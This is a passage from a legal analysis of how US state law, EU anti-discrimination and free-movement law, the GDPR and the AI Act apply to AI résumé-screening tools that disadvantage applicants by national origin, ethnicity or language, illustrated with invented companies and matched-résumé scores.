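Applicants' position has improved under state law. California's Civil Rights Council issued rules on automated decisions in employment that took effect in October 2025. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act through HB 3773, which has been in force since January 2026, and New Jersey's Division on Civil Rights adopted disparate-impact rules in December 2025. New York City has no comparable rule on discrimination by AI, but its Human Rights Law is older and unusually favourable to claimants.

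| Place | Employers covered | Grounds closest to origin and language |
|---|---|---|
| California | 5 or more employees | National origin, including language and accent; immigration status |
| Illinois | 1 or more | National origin, ancestry, citizenship status, work authorization status |
| New Jersey | Any size | National origin, ancestry, nationality |
| New York City | 4 or more | National origin; immigration or citizenship status |

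California's rules fit this subject best. They follow the *Fragante* standard on accent and put the burden of proof on the employer. An employer may require English only if business necessity justifies it. It may treat people differently by immigration status only if it shows, by clear and convincing evidence, that federal immigration law requires it to. A form that accepts only citizens and green-card holders would be very hard to defend under that standard. The law is less clear on refusing to sponsor visas, because the employer can say it objects to the paperwork rather than the person's status.

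The automated-decision rules define a proxy as a characteristic closely correlated with a protected one, and "Hindi (native)" easily fits that definition. The rules warn that systems analysing tone of voice may discriminate by national origin, among other grounds. They treat a firm that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, and require employers to keep the system's data for four years.

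California law partly counters employers' incentive not to test for bias. Evidence of testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a claim or defense, as are how recent and thorough the test was and what the employer did about the results. A company that never tested therefore can't present its ignorance as neutral. But one that wants credit for a test will have to disclose it, so Workday's way of keeping its results privileged would be of little use.

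Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment or hiring, and the law does not mention intent. Employers must also tell applicants that they are using AI, so at least some rejected applicants will know to ask about it. The only proxy the law expressly forbids is the zip code, although its general ban on discriminatory effects would also cover a listed language where it serves as a proxy for national origin. The law also covers work authorization status, which protects many visa holders whom section 1324b leaves out, but it does not require employers to sponsor anyone.

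New Jersey's rules set out the steps for proving disparate impact in state law, so those steps no longer depend on how the federal government interprets Title VII. The rules also apply them to automated tools. The employer has to show that the practice is necessary to achieve a substantial, legitimate and nondiscriminatory interest, which is much stricter than "plausibly related to the job". The state's Division on Civil Rights has said that buying the tool from someone else is no defense. Connecticut went further in October 2026 with SB 5, which expressly bars employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims, according to Mills.

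New York City's law may pose the greatest legal risk to the invented company. A claimant who shows that a group of practices together produces a disparate impact does not have to identify which practice is responsible. The company would then have to prove that each practice either bears a significant relationship to a significant business objective or did not contribute to the disparate impact. That would be harder because the company, like the applicant, can't see the vendor's prompt or model, whereas under Title VII this opacity hurts the applicant.

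### What federal agencies can and can't switch off

The federal retreat from enforcement removes a plaintiff with investigators and subpoena powers, which hurts people who cannot examine the tool themselves. It does not affect private suits under Title VII and section 1981, credit-reporting claims, or state and city law. Title VII preserves state discrimination laws unless they require or permit something it forbids. Section 1324b claims are more vulnerable because, although an individual can file a complaint if the Justice Department does not, the judges who hear it work for that department.

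In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and applicants would mostly rely here on ordinary discrimination law that also covers software. The constitutional argument in the June opinion is a larger threat, because the equal-protection guarantee binds states as well as the federal government. If the Supreme Court accepted that argument for Title VII, employers would soon use it against the rules in New Jersey and Illinois.

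## EU law: which differences by nationality, ethnic origin or language are covered

EU directives require every member state to prohibit indirect discrimination, the equivalent of disparate impact, so the American dispute over disparate impact does not arise for an applicant in Berlin. But EU law has no protected ground as broad as national origin. She first has to work out whether the tool reacted to her ethnic origin, her nationality or only her language, and her rights may then depend on which country she is a citizen of.

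The Racial Equality Directive of 2000 protects everyone from discrimination by ethnic origin but does not cover nationality. Free-movement law protects citizens of EU countries from nationality discrimination, but other foreigners mostly lack that protection. No directive specifically covers language.

### The nationality exclusion

The directive applies to private and public employers and expressly covers selection criteria and recruitment conditions, so it covers résumé scores. Article 3(2) excludes differences in treatment based on nationality, as well as any treatment arising from the legal status of people from outside the EU. Without that exclusion, applicants could have used the directive to challenge ordinary work-permit rules.

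The Racial Equality Directive excludes differences of treatment based on nationality, but it still protects foreign nationals from discrimination based on ethnic origin. A Turkish citizen can sue a Berlin employer that rejected him for being ethnically Turkish. He can't use the directive against an employer that asks to see his work permit, and he probably can't use it against one that hires only people with EU passports.

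An employer accused of ethnic discrimination can therefore argue that it treated the applicant differently because of nationality. Whether that argument succeeds depends on how nationality is distinguished from ethnic origin. The directive defines neither term, so the Court of Justice of the EU has had to draw the distinction in cases about garage doors, electricity meters, a car loan and public housing.

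### *Feryn*, *CHEZ* and *Jyske Finans*

Of those four cases, only *Feryn* (2008) is about hiring. The director of a Belgian firm that installed garage doors said publicly that he would not employ "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people of foreign background, because customers did not want them in their homes. The Court held that the statement was direct discrimination. The finding did not depend on identifying a victim (Math, 2026, *Discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin*). An employer that publishes a similar statement in a job advert, perhaps one drafted by a language model, could break the law before anyone applies.

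*CHEZ* (2015) concerned an electricity company in Bulgaria that put its meters about six metres up the poles in a mainly Roma district, out of residents' reach, and at under two metres elsewhere. The Court held that the practice was direct discrimination if the company had introduced or kept it for reasons relating to the ethnic origin of most of the district's residents. The EU's list of ethnic markers, which includes language, also comes from this judgment.

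The company had selected by district, a criterion similar to the American zip code, so a proxy that looks neutral can amount to direct discrimination. This helps claimants because employers can justify indirect discrimination but, with narrow exceptions, cannot justify direct discrimination.

The woman who brought the case ran a shop in the district and was not Roma, but the Court let her claim because she suffered the same disadvantage as the Roma residents, for the same reason. A German with no Turkish ancestors who studied in Istanbul could rely on that ruling if a hiring tool marked her down as if she were Turkish. The American with the Bangalore degree, who is in the same position, would have a doubtful disparate-impact claim under Title VII.

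In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court found no discrimination based on ethnic origin. A Danish lender had asked Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, for extra proof of identity because he was born outside the EU and the European Free Trade Association. The Court held that country of birth alone does not establish ethnic origin, since one cannot assume that each state has only one ethnic group. It found no indirect discrimination either, because the claim did not identify a particular ethnic group that the rule put at a disadvantage.

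A tool that took ten points off for a birthplace in Turkey could have benefited from that reasoning.

Two later judgments involved criteria even closer to the signals that hiring tools pick up. In *Maniero* (2018), a German foundation offered scholarships only to people who had passed Germany's first state law examination, which excluded a man with a law degree from Armenia. The Court saw no evidence that the condition affected people of one ethnic group more than others. In *Land Oberösterreich* (2021), an Austrian region required non-EU nationals to prove they knew German to receive housing assistance. The Court held that a rule for non-EU nationals in general was based on nationality and therefore fell outside the directive.

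### What *Slagelse* changed

The judgment of December 18, 2025 in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* made the directive considerably more useful to applicants. It concerned a Danish law on public housing estates that do badly on at least two of four measures: employment, education, crime and income. If "immigrants and their descendants from non-Western countries" have also made up more than half of such an estate's residents for five years, the law requires a plan to cut public family housing there to at most 40% of homes, and tenants may lose their leases. An estate that does as badly on the same measures but has fewer such residents needs no plan.

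The tenants who challenged the law were mostly Danish citizens, including all eleven from Copenhagen. Denmark replied that its category was based only on birthplace and citizenship, as in *Jyske Finans*. Denmark also argued, according to Math, that "non-Western" covers 88% of the world's population, who share no ethnicity.

The Court agreed that neither nationality nor country of birth is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, but held that both can count together with other factors. The Danish category could amount to ethnic origin because it combined a person's birthplace with the parents' birthplace and nationality, and then divided countries into Western and non-Western.

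The law in *Slagelse* did not fall outside the directive just because it used a broad category. The Court reasoned that the directive would lose its effect if it stopped applying whenever several ethnic groups suffer the same discrimination. The category in *Feryn*, "allochtonen", was just as broad. The same reasoning applies to indirect discrimination, so a claimant need not show that a practice harms only one ethnic group.

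In Berlin, a claimant could therefore treat the Polish and Turkish speakers as one disadvantaged group. After *Jyske Finans*, the company would have argued that these speakers do not share an ethnic origin.

The Court left the final decision on the housing law to the Danish courts. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), notes that the Court's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), published in July, restates both holdings without narrowing them.

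### Criticism, and a Danish ruling the other way

De Vries and Ganty (2026), in *Race, Housing, and the Limits of EU Anti-Discrimination Law*, welcome the ruling on several ethnic groups but object that the Court still requires more than one factor. They argue that in practice a single feature, such as a surname or nationality, can be the whole reason for treating someone badly if people take it as a sign of ethnicity. They see a significant loophole for governments that base exclusions on unprotected criteria.

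The loophole may be smaller than feared, because the rule limits only what a court may infer from a surname or birthplace alone, and a claimant can add other evidence. A district is also a single feature, and the claim in *CHEZ* could still succeed with evidence of why the company had picked that district. In Denmark, the documents behind the housing law provided plenty of such evidence because they discussed the country's changing ethnic composition. A scoring model comes with no such documents, so the loophole matters more for software than for legislation.

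*Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* describes the judgment as a missed opportunity to define ethnic origin, but expresses the hope that it definitively departs from *Jyske Finans*. That seems optimistic, because the Court cited *Jyske Finans* with approval on the need for several factors to establish ethnic origin, and *Maniero* on the meaning of disadvantage.

In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court, Højesteret, rejected the claims of tenants on a different estate, in Helsingør, where the landlord had given notice to the tenants of seven stairwells. According to the court's announcement, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (2026), use of the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination. A newspaper report, B.T.'s *Højesteret* (2026), quotes the court's summary that nothing in the case gave grounds for finding indirect discrimination.

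De Vries and Ganty had thought the EU ruling left very little room to deny direct discrimination. A German judge doesn't have to follow the Danish ruling, but a claimant in Berlin shouldn't assume that a combination of birthplace and nationality will always count as ethnic origin.

### Would a tool's score count as ethnic origin?

Suppose a matched-résumé test of two tools changes a German applicant's résumé one signal at a time, and then changes all the signals together. The invented marks below are averages over many runs:

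| Version of the résumé | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| German name, no Turkish listed, Berlin degree | 82 | 82 |
| Turkish name only | 81 | 82 |
| "Turkish (native)" only | 81 | 82 |
| Istanbul degree only | 80 | 72 |
| All three changes | 72 | 72 |

Both tools take ten points off the full Turkish résumé. In Tool A, the separate deductions for the name, language and degree add up to only four points, and the other six appear when all three occur together. The combination makes it much more likely that the applicant is Turkish, but it is hard to see what it could reveal about skill in testing software.

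Tool A therefore has much in common with the Danish category. Language is on the Court's list of ethnic markers, a name is evidence of descent, and the place of study gives some indication of background. The list is not exhaustive, so names and degrees can count even though they are not on it. A claimant would have a strong argument that these factors together amount to ethnic origin.

Tool B reacts only to the degree. The employer would cite *Maniero*, and the claimant would need evidence that penalising Istanbul degrees puts people of Turkish or Kurdish origin at a particular disadvantage. Such evidence should be easier to find than in *Maniero*, since most people with Istanbul degrees presumably grew up in Turkey. But the claim would be for indirect discrimination, so the employer could defend it by showing that the Berlin course teaches something the job needs.

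Even for Tool A, direct discrimination is less certain. In *Slagelse* the Court held that it is enough if a consideration relating to ethnic origin determined the decision to introduce the difference in treatment. The company bought a tool that compares résumés with job descriptions, and nobody there made such a decision.

The claimant could answer that EU law, unlike US law, generally doesn't require intent for direct discrimination. The combination of ethnic markers determined the score, which determined who got an interview. The claimant's argument seems stronger, because otherwise an employer could avoid direct discrimination by delegating the choice to a model it doesn't understand. But the Court has developed its test in cases where people had reasons for their decisions, and a national judge could reasonably hesitate to apply it to a model's weights. If so, the claim can continue as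 indirect discrimination.

### Free movement: the protection of EU citizens

A Polish applicant also has rights that do not depend on ethnic origin. Article 45 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits nationality discrimination between workers from the member states, including in access to jobs. Regulation 492/2011 adds that recruitment may not depend on "medical, vocational or other criteria" that discriminate by nationality. Both apply without national implementing laws.

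The clearest breach is an advert for German citizens only, but a badly adapted application form is more likely. If the company reuses its New York questions in Berlin, the form might ask whether the applicant is a German citizen or has a residence permit. A Polish citizen doesn't need a permit and would truthfully answer no. Software that rejects everyone who answers no would then exclude people with a full right to take the job.

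Article 45 also binds private employers. Roman Angonese, an Italian whose first language was German, applied to a private bank in Bolzano, in the bilingual north of Italy. As proof that applicants knew both Italian and German, the bank accepted only the certificate local authorities issued after an exam in Bolzano. Angonese was bilingual but had been studying in Vienna and did not have the certificate. In *Angonese* (2000), the Court held that the bank could require both languages but could not reject all other proof.

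Most residents of the province were Italian, so the condition disadvantaged people from other member states, even though it also excluded most Italians. A tool that recognises only German language certificates, or gives credit for English only when the applicant studied in an English-speaking country, would have the same defect.

### Why a Polish claimant may need no statistics

In *O'Flynn* (1996), the Court held that a condition is indirectly discriminatory if it is by its nature liable to affect migrant workers more than national workers, unless it is justified. O'Flynn, an Irishman who had worked in Britain, buried his son in Ireland. The British authorities refused to help with the cost because their scheme paid only for burials in the United Kingdom. He did not have to show that this condition actually affected a substantially higher proportion of migrant workers.

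If machine translation loses qualifications in the Berlin case, Polish citizens are obviously more likely to be affected than German citizens. A Polish claimant could argue this without statistics or access to the company's records. She would still have to show that translation can lower a score, for example by submitting the same résumé in Polish and in English.

In principle, the Racial Equality Directive also allows claimants to prove discrimination without statistics. But the claims in *Jyske Finans* and *Maniero* failed because nothing showed which ethnic group was worse off, so a free-movement claim is considerably easier to start.

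### Languages the job requires

Free-movement law allows employers to require linguistic knowledge "required by reason of the nature of the post" (Regulation 492/2011), and the Court has read this exception fairly generously. In *Groener* (1989), a Dutch art teacher failed an oral test in Irish and could not get a permanent job at a Dublin college, although she would have taught in English. The Court accepted the requirement because Ireland had a policy of promoting its national language and teachers had a part in it. The level required still had to be proportionate, and the college could not insist that applicants had learned Irish in Ireland.

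A software company has no national language to promote, so it would have to base any language requirement on the needs of the job. Its testers need good working English, so it may test their English or ask them to apply in English. Requiring "native-level" English would be as hard to justify after *Groener* as it is under Title VII.

The exception would not help a tool that takes marks off for Polish, because ignorance of Polish is not a requirement of the job. It also does not cover lower scores caused by translation. The company invited people to apply in any language, and a candidate who applied in Polish may speak excellent English. The company could reply that someone who chooses Polish for an English-speaking job is probably less comfortable in English. That might be true on average, but a short English test would measure each candidate's English directly and avoid penalising those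 who speak it well.

### Applicants from outside the EU

Article 18 of the same treaty prohibits nationality discrimination in general terms, but the Court held in *Vatsouras* (2009) that it does not cover differences in treatment between EU citizens and people from other countries. Non-EU nationals therefore depend on whichever directive or agreement covers their status, and many of those instruments guarantee equality only after hiring.

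| Status | Equal access to jobs | Equal conditions once hired |
|---|---|---|
| EU long-term resident, normally after five years | Yes, except some jobs reserved by law or involving public authority | Yes |
| Holder of a single permit for residence and work | No | Yes |
| Holder of an EU Blue Card for highly qualified work | No | Yes |
| Turkish worker under the EU's association agreement with Turkey | No, but free to take any job after four years of legal employment | Yes |
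| Spouse of an EU citizen who has moved to another member state | Yes | Yes |

The Blue Card is an example of the limited protection in the second column. It lets an Indian tester take a highly qualified job in Berlin, and the company must then pay her on the same terms as a German. But the Blue Card directive does not give her a right to equal consideration if the company prefers to interview Germans.

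Turkish citizens have more rights than most other non-EU citizens because of decisions made under a 1963 association agreement. After four years of legal work in Germany, a Turkish employee may take any paid job there without the authorities' approval. The employee can enforce this right against the state. The rule on equal treatment between Turkish and EU workers covers pay and other working conditions, but it does not oblige a private company to consider a Turkish applicant on equal terms.

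Even the long-term resident's position is weaker than it appears in the table. Directives bind member states, but they bind private employers only through national law. Germany lets long-term residents take almost any job, but its main equality statute does not list nationality as a protected ground. A long-term resident rejected for his Turkish nationality would have to persuade a German court to interpret the statute in line with the directive, and there are limits to how far a court can depart from the statute's wording.

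The family member's right to equal treatment is easy to overlook. A Turkish man married to a Polish woman who works in Berlin has this right through her, including in access to jobs. He would not have it if he were married to a German who had never lived in another member state. Employers are unlikely to ask about these circumstances on a hiring form, and automatically rejecting applicants with non-EU passports would exclude him in either case.

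### What the Charter adds on language

Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits discrimination on any ground and lists language as an example. It is the only general EU provision that does so, but it offers Berlin applicants limited help. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states only when they implement EU law. In *Egenberger* (2018), the Court of Justice let individuals rely on Article 21 against private employers, but that case was about religion, which a directive already covers. No directive prohibits language discrimination in private hiring.

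The Charter matters when the EU itself recruits. In *Italy v Commission* (2012), the Court annulled staff competition notices that were published in full only in English, French and German and that limited candidates' second language to those three. An EU institution would face similar objections if it ranked applicants with a tool that worked well only in English.

A Polish applicant might also cite Article 21 to support a narrow reading of the language exception, because Article 45 already brings her case under EU law. For a German citizen who applies in Turkish, the Charter adds little to the ethnic origin argument she already has.

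### National laws: Germany, France and Finland

Member states may protect people on more grounds than the directives require, and their laws vary widely. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act of 2006 (AGG) covers race and ethnic origin but lists neither nationality nor language. German works-constitution law requires employers and works councils to prevent nationality discrimination, but only among people already working in the business. Berlin's own anti-discrimination act includes language but applies to public bodies, not private companies.

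German courts have nevertheless examined language requirements as possible discrimination by ethnic origin. In 2017 the Federal Labour Court held that an advert asking for "German as a mother tongue" indirectly discriminated by ethnic origin, since people acquire a mother tongue in early childhood and can't change it later. The applicant in that case spoke very good German, but their first language was Russian. By contrast, in 2010 the same court upheld the dismissal of a Spanish-born factory worker who could not read written work instructions in German, even though his employer had given him opportunities to learn. An employer can therefore require skill in a language if the work needs it, but can hardly require that it be the applicant's mother tongue.

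The 2017 case involved several ethnic groups, because native speakers of Russian, Turkish and Polish were all at a disadvantage. *Slagelse* now gives the approach taken in that case firmer support in EU law.

French law gives applicants more protection. The Labour Code prohibits discrimination based on actual or supposed membership of an ethnic group or nation, on surname, and on the ability to express oneself in a language other than French. The last ground closely fits a CV line such as "Turkish (native)" or "Hindi (native)". If the company opened a Paris office and its tool deducted points for that line, the claimant could rely on the statute without having to argue about what the language reveals. The ground does not cover weak French.

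Finland's Non-Discrimination Act lists origin, nationality and language as protected grounds, and a tribunal there has applied it to automated credit scoring. In 2018 the National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal considered the case of a man whom a finance company had refused credit. The company's scoring system awarded points based partly on sex, age, place of residence and first language. He would have received the loan if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. The tribunal prohibited the practice and backed its order with a conditional fine of €100,000.

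That case concerned lending, and the company had chosen language as a variable, which makes it simpler than a case where a model learned the pattern on its own. The tribunal did not have to decide whether Finnish speakers are an ethnic group, or how many factors define one, but in Germany the same facts would raise both issues.

### The Berlin applicants

The tool treated all applicants whose applications it translated the same way, but their legal positions differ. The table shows the most promising legal ground for each type of applicant and each possible cause. It assumes that only the Polish citizen has moved between EU countries and that no applicant has a special family status.

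| Cause of the rejection | Polish citizen | Turkish citizen | German citizen of Turkish descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifications lost in translation | Nationality, indirect; also ethnic origin | Ethnic origin, indirect | Ethnic origin, indirect |
| Name, language and degree together | Ethnic origin, arguably direct; also nationality | Ethnic origin, arguably direct | Ethnic origin, arguably direct |
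| Foreign degree alone | Nationality, indirect | Ethnic origin, indirect, with evidence of who is affected | The same as for the Turkish citizen |
| A form that accepts only German citizens | Nationality, direct | Outside the Racial Equality Directive; weak even for a long-term resident | Not affected |

The Polish citizen has the strongest case in nearly every row. For the translated applications, she can rely on *O'Flynn*, and the company would then have to explain why it invited applications in Polish if its tool could not read them properly.

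The company can't easily use the nationality exclusion against the Turkish citizen's claim about translation. The tool did not use his citizenship, and it treated German citizens who wrote in Turkish the same way. That is useful evidence for him, because it suggests that the disadvantage depends on language and origin, regardless of citizenship. If the form had rejected him because of his citizenship, the exclusion would probably defeat his claim under the directive.

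The German citizen of Turkish descent has the same ethnic-origin claim. Her German citizenship does not weaken it, just as Danish citizenship did not rule out the tenants' claims before the EU court. But she can't rely on free-movement law, which doesn't normally cover people who have stayed in their own country. She could if she had taken her degree in Warsaw. Since *Kraus* (1993), which concerned a German with a master's degree from Edinburgh, citizens who study in another member state have been able to rely on free movement when they come home. If the tool took the same ten points off a Warsaw degree as off an Istanbul one, she could challenge the Warsaw deduction under Article 45, but to challenge the Istanbul one she would have to prove a connection with ethnic origin.

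## EU law: proving a claim, and who is liable

The rejected applicants in Berlin have to prove less under EU law than those in New York do under US law, though they know no more about the model. Someone who alleges discrimination by ethnic origin only has to establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. The Racial Equality Directive requires every member state to have this rule for both direct and indirect discrimination.

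The free-movement regulation has no such rule. A Polish applicant whose qualifications were omitted in translation should therefore claim discrimination based on ethnic origin as well as nationality, even though nationality is her stronger ground in other ways.

Germany's equality statute, the AGG, as passed in 2006, gives a rejected applicant two months to make a written claim. The Court of Justice held in *Bulicke* (2010) that the period should run from when the applicant learns of the alleged discrimination. That could help someone who finds out months later that a model scored them.

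### Facts that raise a presumption

Galina Meister's case shows how hard the first step can be. She was a Russian national in her forties with a Russian engineering degree, which Germany treated as equivalent to a German one. A company advertised for an experienced software developer, rejected her, published a similar advert and rejected her again, without an interview or a reason. She sued for discrimination by sex, age and ethnic origin, and asked to see the file of the person it had hired.

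The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), held that Meister had no right to that information. But a national court could count the company's refusal to disclose anything as one of the facts pointing to discrimination. It could also consider that the company did not invite her to an interview even though it did not dispute her expertise. Meister lost when the case returned to Germany. According to National Law Review, the Federal Labour Court found no evidence of discrimination and held that the refusal alone could not raise a presumption of discrimination.

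A Berlin applicant therefore needs more evidence than the company's silence. The company's pass rates would help, but she doesn't have them. She could use an advert asking for native speakers, or a matched-résumé test in which the Turkish version did worse. Two copies of her own application, one in Polish and one in English, would also be evidence if the tool treated them differently.

German labour courts ask whether such facts make it more likely than not that ethnic origin contributed to the rejection, even if it was not the main reason. An applicant whose mark fell from 67 to 60 when the cut-off was 78 could therefore still receive compensation in Berlin, although she would have no claim under section 1981 in New York. The AGG caps this compensation at three months' pay for people the employer would not have hired anyway.

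Once a court presumes discrimination, an employer is at a disadvantage if it does not understand how its model works. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system that employees could not understand. It held that if women earned less than men on average across a fairly large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. An employer that cannot explain how its AI tool scored an applicant is in much the same position.

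An Italian court has applied this approach to software. Deliveroo ranked its couriers partly by whether they turned up for booked shifts, and the ranking ignored their reasons, so it penalised strikers. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found indirect discrimination, after the company had said little about how the ranking worked, and awarded €50,000 to the unions that sued. (The Court of Justice has since held that trade-union beliefs are not a protected ground under the directive involved, but the reasoning about proof doesn't depend on that.)

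Many courts don't apply the burden-of-proof rule well. In a July 13, 2026 report on the EU's equality directives, the European Commission found that fourteen governments and three quarters of the equality bodies it surveyed had met significant obstacles in applying the rule, mainly because judges and lawyers did not know or understand it.

### Direct or indirect discrimination by proxy

The Commission also acknowledges that algorithmic discrimination can be hard to classify as direct or indirect. The classification matters because objective justification is a defense only to indirect discrimination. For direct discrimination based on ethnic origin, the directive allows little beyond a genuine occupational requirement or measures to help a disadvantaged group, and neither is likely to apply to testing software.

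A model's scores might predict testers' performance fairly well even though it takes points off for "Turkish (native)". If the discrimination is indirect, the employer can argue that predicting performance is a legitimate aim and that the deduction is necessary to achieve it, but the accuracy of the scores is irrelevant if the discrimination is direct.

In a 2018 article that the Commission cites, law professor Philipp Hacker expected most algorithmic bias to count as indirect discrimination, because models usually rely on features that look neutral. *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that lawyers accepted this view too readily and that some algorithmic bias is direct discrimination.

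Part of the argument rests on proxies that only one group can have. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch training centre turned down its best candidate because she was pregnant. The Court held that this was direct sex discrimination because only women can be refused a job for being pregnant. It made no difference that the other candidates were also women.

"Turkish (native)" is a less exact proxy. Kurds and Armenians from Turkey may list it, and so may a German who grew up in Istanbul. This mix would have been a serious objection before *Slagelse*. Now that several ethnic groups can count together, a claimant can answer that nearly everyone who lists Turkish as a native language belongs to some ethnic minority in Germany. The German from Istanbul is still an exception, and a court that wanted an exact match could reject the proxy because of him.

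A claimant can also compare the model with a recruiter who marks down Turkish applicants without realising it. Few lawyers would call that indirect discrimination merely because the bias was unconscious, so it would be odd if the employer gained an extra defense by using software to do the same thing. But nobody can be sure that the model lowers marks for the same reason. A model that can infer ethnicity from the languages an applicant lists, like those Tan and colleagues tested, may still have lowered the mark for another reason.

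The Court of Justice has not settled whether discrimination through a machine-learned proxy is direct or indirect. A claimant can plead both, and would be unwise to rely on direct discrimination alone. Where poor translation is the cause, indirect discrimination clearly fits better, because the tool handles the language badly regardless of who wrote the text.

The company would then have to justify its use of machine translation. Handling applications in many languages at a reasonable cost is a legitimate aim. But a translation that mistranslates a degree title as a job does not help the company find better testers, so the means are hardly appropriate. They don't look necessary either, because a person spending ten minutes on each could check all 150 translated applications the company received in a year in 25 hours. In Berlin the company has to show that there was no reasonable alternative,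 whereas under Title VII the applicant has to prove that a less harmful alternative would work equally well.

### What the GDPR lets an applicant find out

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives applicants considerably more access to information than the equality law at issue in *Meister*. Applicants can ask an employer for a copy of the personal data it holds on them, which would normally include the score. The employer has a month to answer and can extend that by two more months in complex cases, so someone with a two-month deadline under the AGG should ask at once.

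Article 22 of the GDPR also prohibits, in principle, decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The regulation's preamble gives the example of online recruitment without human intervention. The Berlin company's recruiter sees only the applicants above the cut-off, so everyone below it has received such a decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as *SCHUFA*, the Court of Justice of the EU held that calculating a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a woman's loan application. SCHUFA, the German credit agency that scored her, told her the score and the general method but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that its clients made the actual decisions, which is similar to employers' frequent argument that a human makes the final choice. If the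 Court had accepted this, the woman could not have obtained an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the lender would not have known how the score was calculated.

The same gap exists between an employer and a vendor. But the ruling relied on a finding that low scores almost always led to refusal, as Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out. If recruiters reviewed the Berlin rejections and reversed one in a hundred, the score would still be the decision, but if they reversed a third, the company could fairly say that people were deciding.

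The GDPR allows solely automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. European data protection authorities have accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post might need automatic screening. By comparison, the Berlin company received 600 applications in a year. Even where an exception applies, the applicant can normally give her own view, contest the result and demand that a person review the case.

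She can also demand an explanation. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The credit firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was good. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse a failure to explain it.

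The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For a job applicant, that is almost a matched-résumé test. She could ask what her score would have been without "Turkish (native)" on her résumé, or if she had applied in English. She can't insist on those answers, because the employer may choose another adequate form of explanation, but a refusal to give them would look bad in court. The reasons a language model writes alongside a score would be a poor substitute for those answers.

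If a vendor is the firm responsible for the data and claims a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. In Mobley's case in California, by contrast, Workday could withhold all its bias-testing data because of attorney-client privilege. However, an applicant's rights under the GDPR cover only her own data, not the pass rates for Polish and German applicants that she would need for a statistical claim.

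These rights may change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 to allow an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a human could make it. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) warns that this could make automation the default in employment. The proposal would also give companies more grounds to refuse access requests as abusive. According to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, an early draft by the member states dropped the changes to Article 22. The member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but must now negotiate with the European Parliament, so the existing rules still apply.

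### Notice and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act will help applicants who don't know that a model scored them. Article 26(11) requires an employer to tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles a person to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, neither provision requires the decision to be fully automated.

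Lawmakers postponed the rules for high-risk recruitment systems until December 2, 2027. It is safer to assume that both rights begin then, although an applicant might argue that she already has the right to an explanation, because Article 86 is in a separate chapter and most of the act began to apply in August 2026. But that right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk were also postponed.

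| Right | When it applies | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of personal data, including a score (GDPR) | Whoever made the decision | In force |
| Explanation of an automated decision (GDPR) | The decision was fully automated, or someone drew strongly on the score | In force |
| Notice that the employer uses AI (AI Act) | The tool made the decision or assisted with it | December 2, 2027 |
| Explanation of the tool's role (AI Act) | The decision relied on the tool's output and seriously affected the applicant | Probably December 2, 2027 |

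### Situation testing from outside

In situation testing, two people who differ in only one respect, such as ethnic origin, apply for the same job or flat. Sixteen member states allow it as proof of discrimination, according to the European Commission, and half the equality bodies surveyed use it or a related method. It suits hiring tools because testers don't need access to the model.

A tester would send pairs of applications to real vacancies. One version might have a German name and list German, and the other a Turkish name and "Turkish (native)". The rest of the two applications would have to be equivalent but not identical, because software that detects duplicates might reject both. The tester would write two equally good résumés and swap the names and languages between them from one vacancy to the next, so that small differences in wording would not always favour the same group.

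The tester sees only invitations and rejections, not scores. If the cut-off is 75 and the tool takes ten points off the Turkish version, a résumé worth 95 gets an interview either way, and one worth 60 never does. Only résumés worth from 75 to just under 85 would expose the deduction, so testers should send decent but unremarkable ones. They also need many pairs, because a single pair in which only one version is invited proves little, especially if the tool's scores vary from run to run. If ten pairs had different results for the two versions and the German version won nine, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 2% of the time.

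The testers themselves probably can't claim compensation. In *Kratzer* (2016), the Court of Justice held that EU equality law does not protect someone who applies only in order to sue. The test results would support a real applicant's claim, ideally that of someone who applied for the same job in the same month. They would show that applications with Turkish signals fare worse, but not whether the tool or a recruiter was responsible. The employer is liable either way, so that uncertainty matters mainly to the vendor.

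Equality bodies also use mystery shopping, in which an investigator asks a firm to discriminate and sees whether it agrees. An investigator could pose as an employer and ask a vendor to set up its tool to favour people who grew up in Germany.

### Equality bodies and weak sanctions

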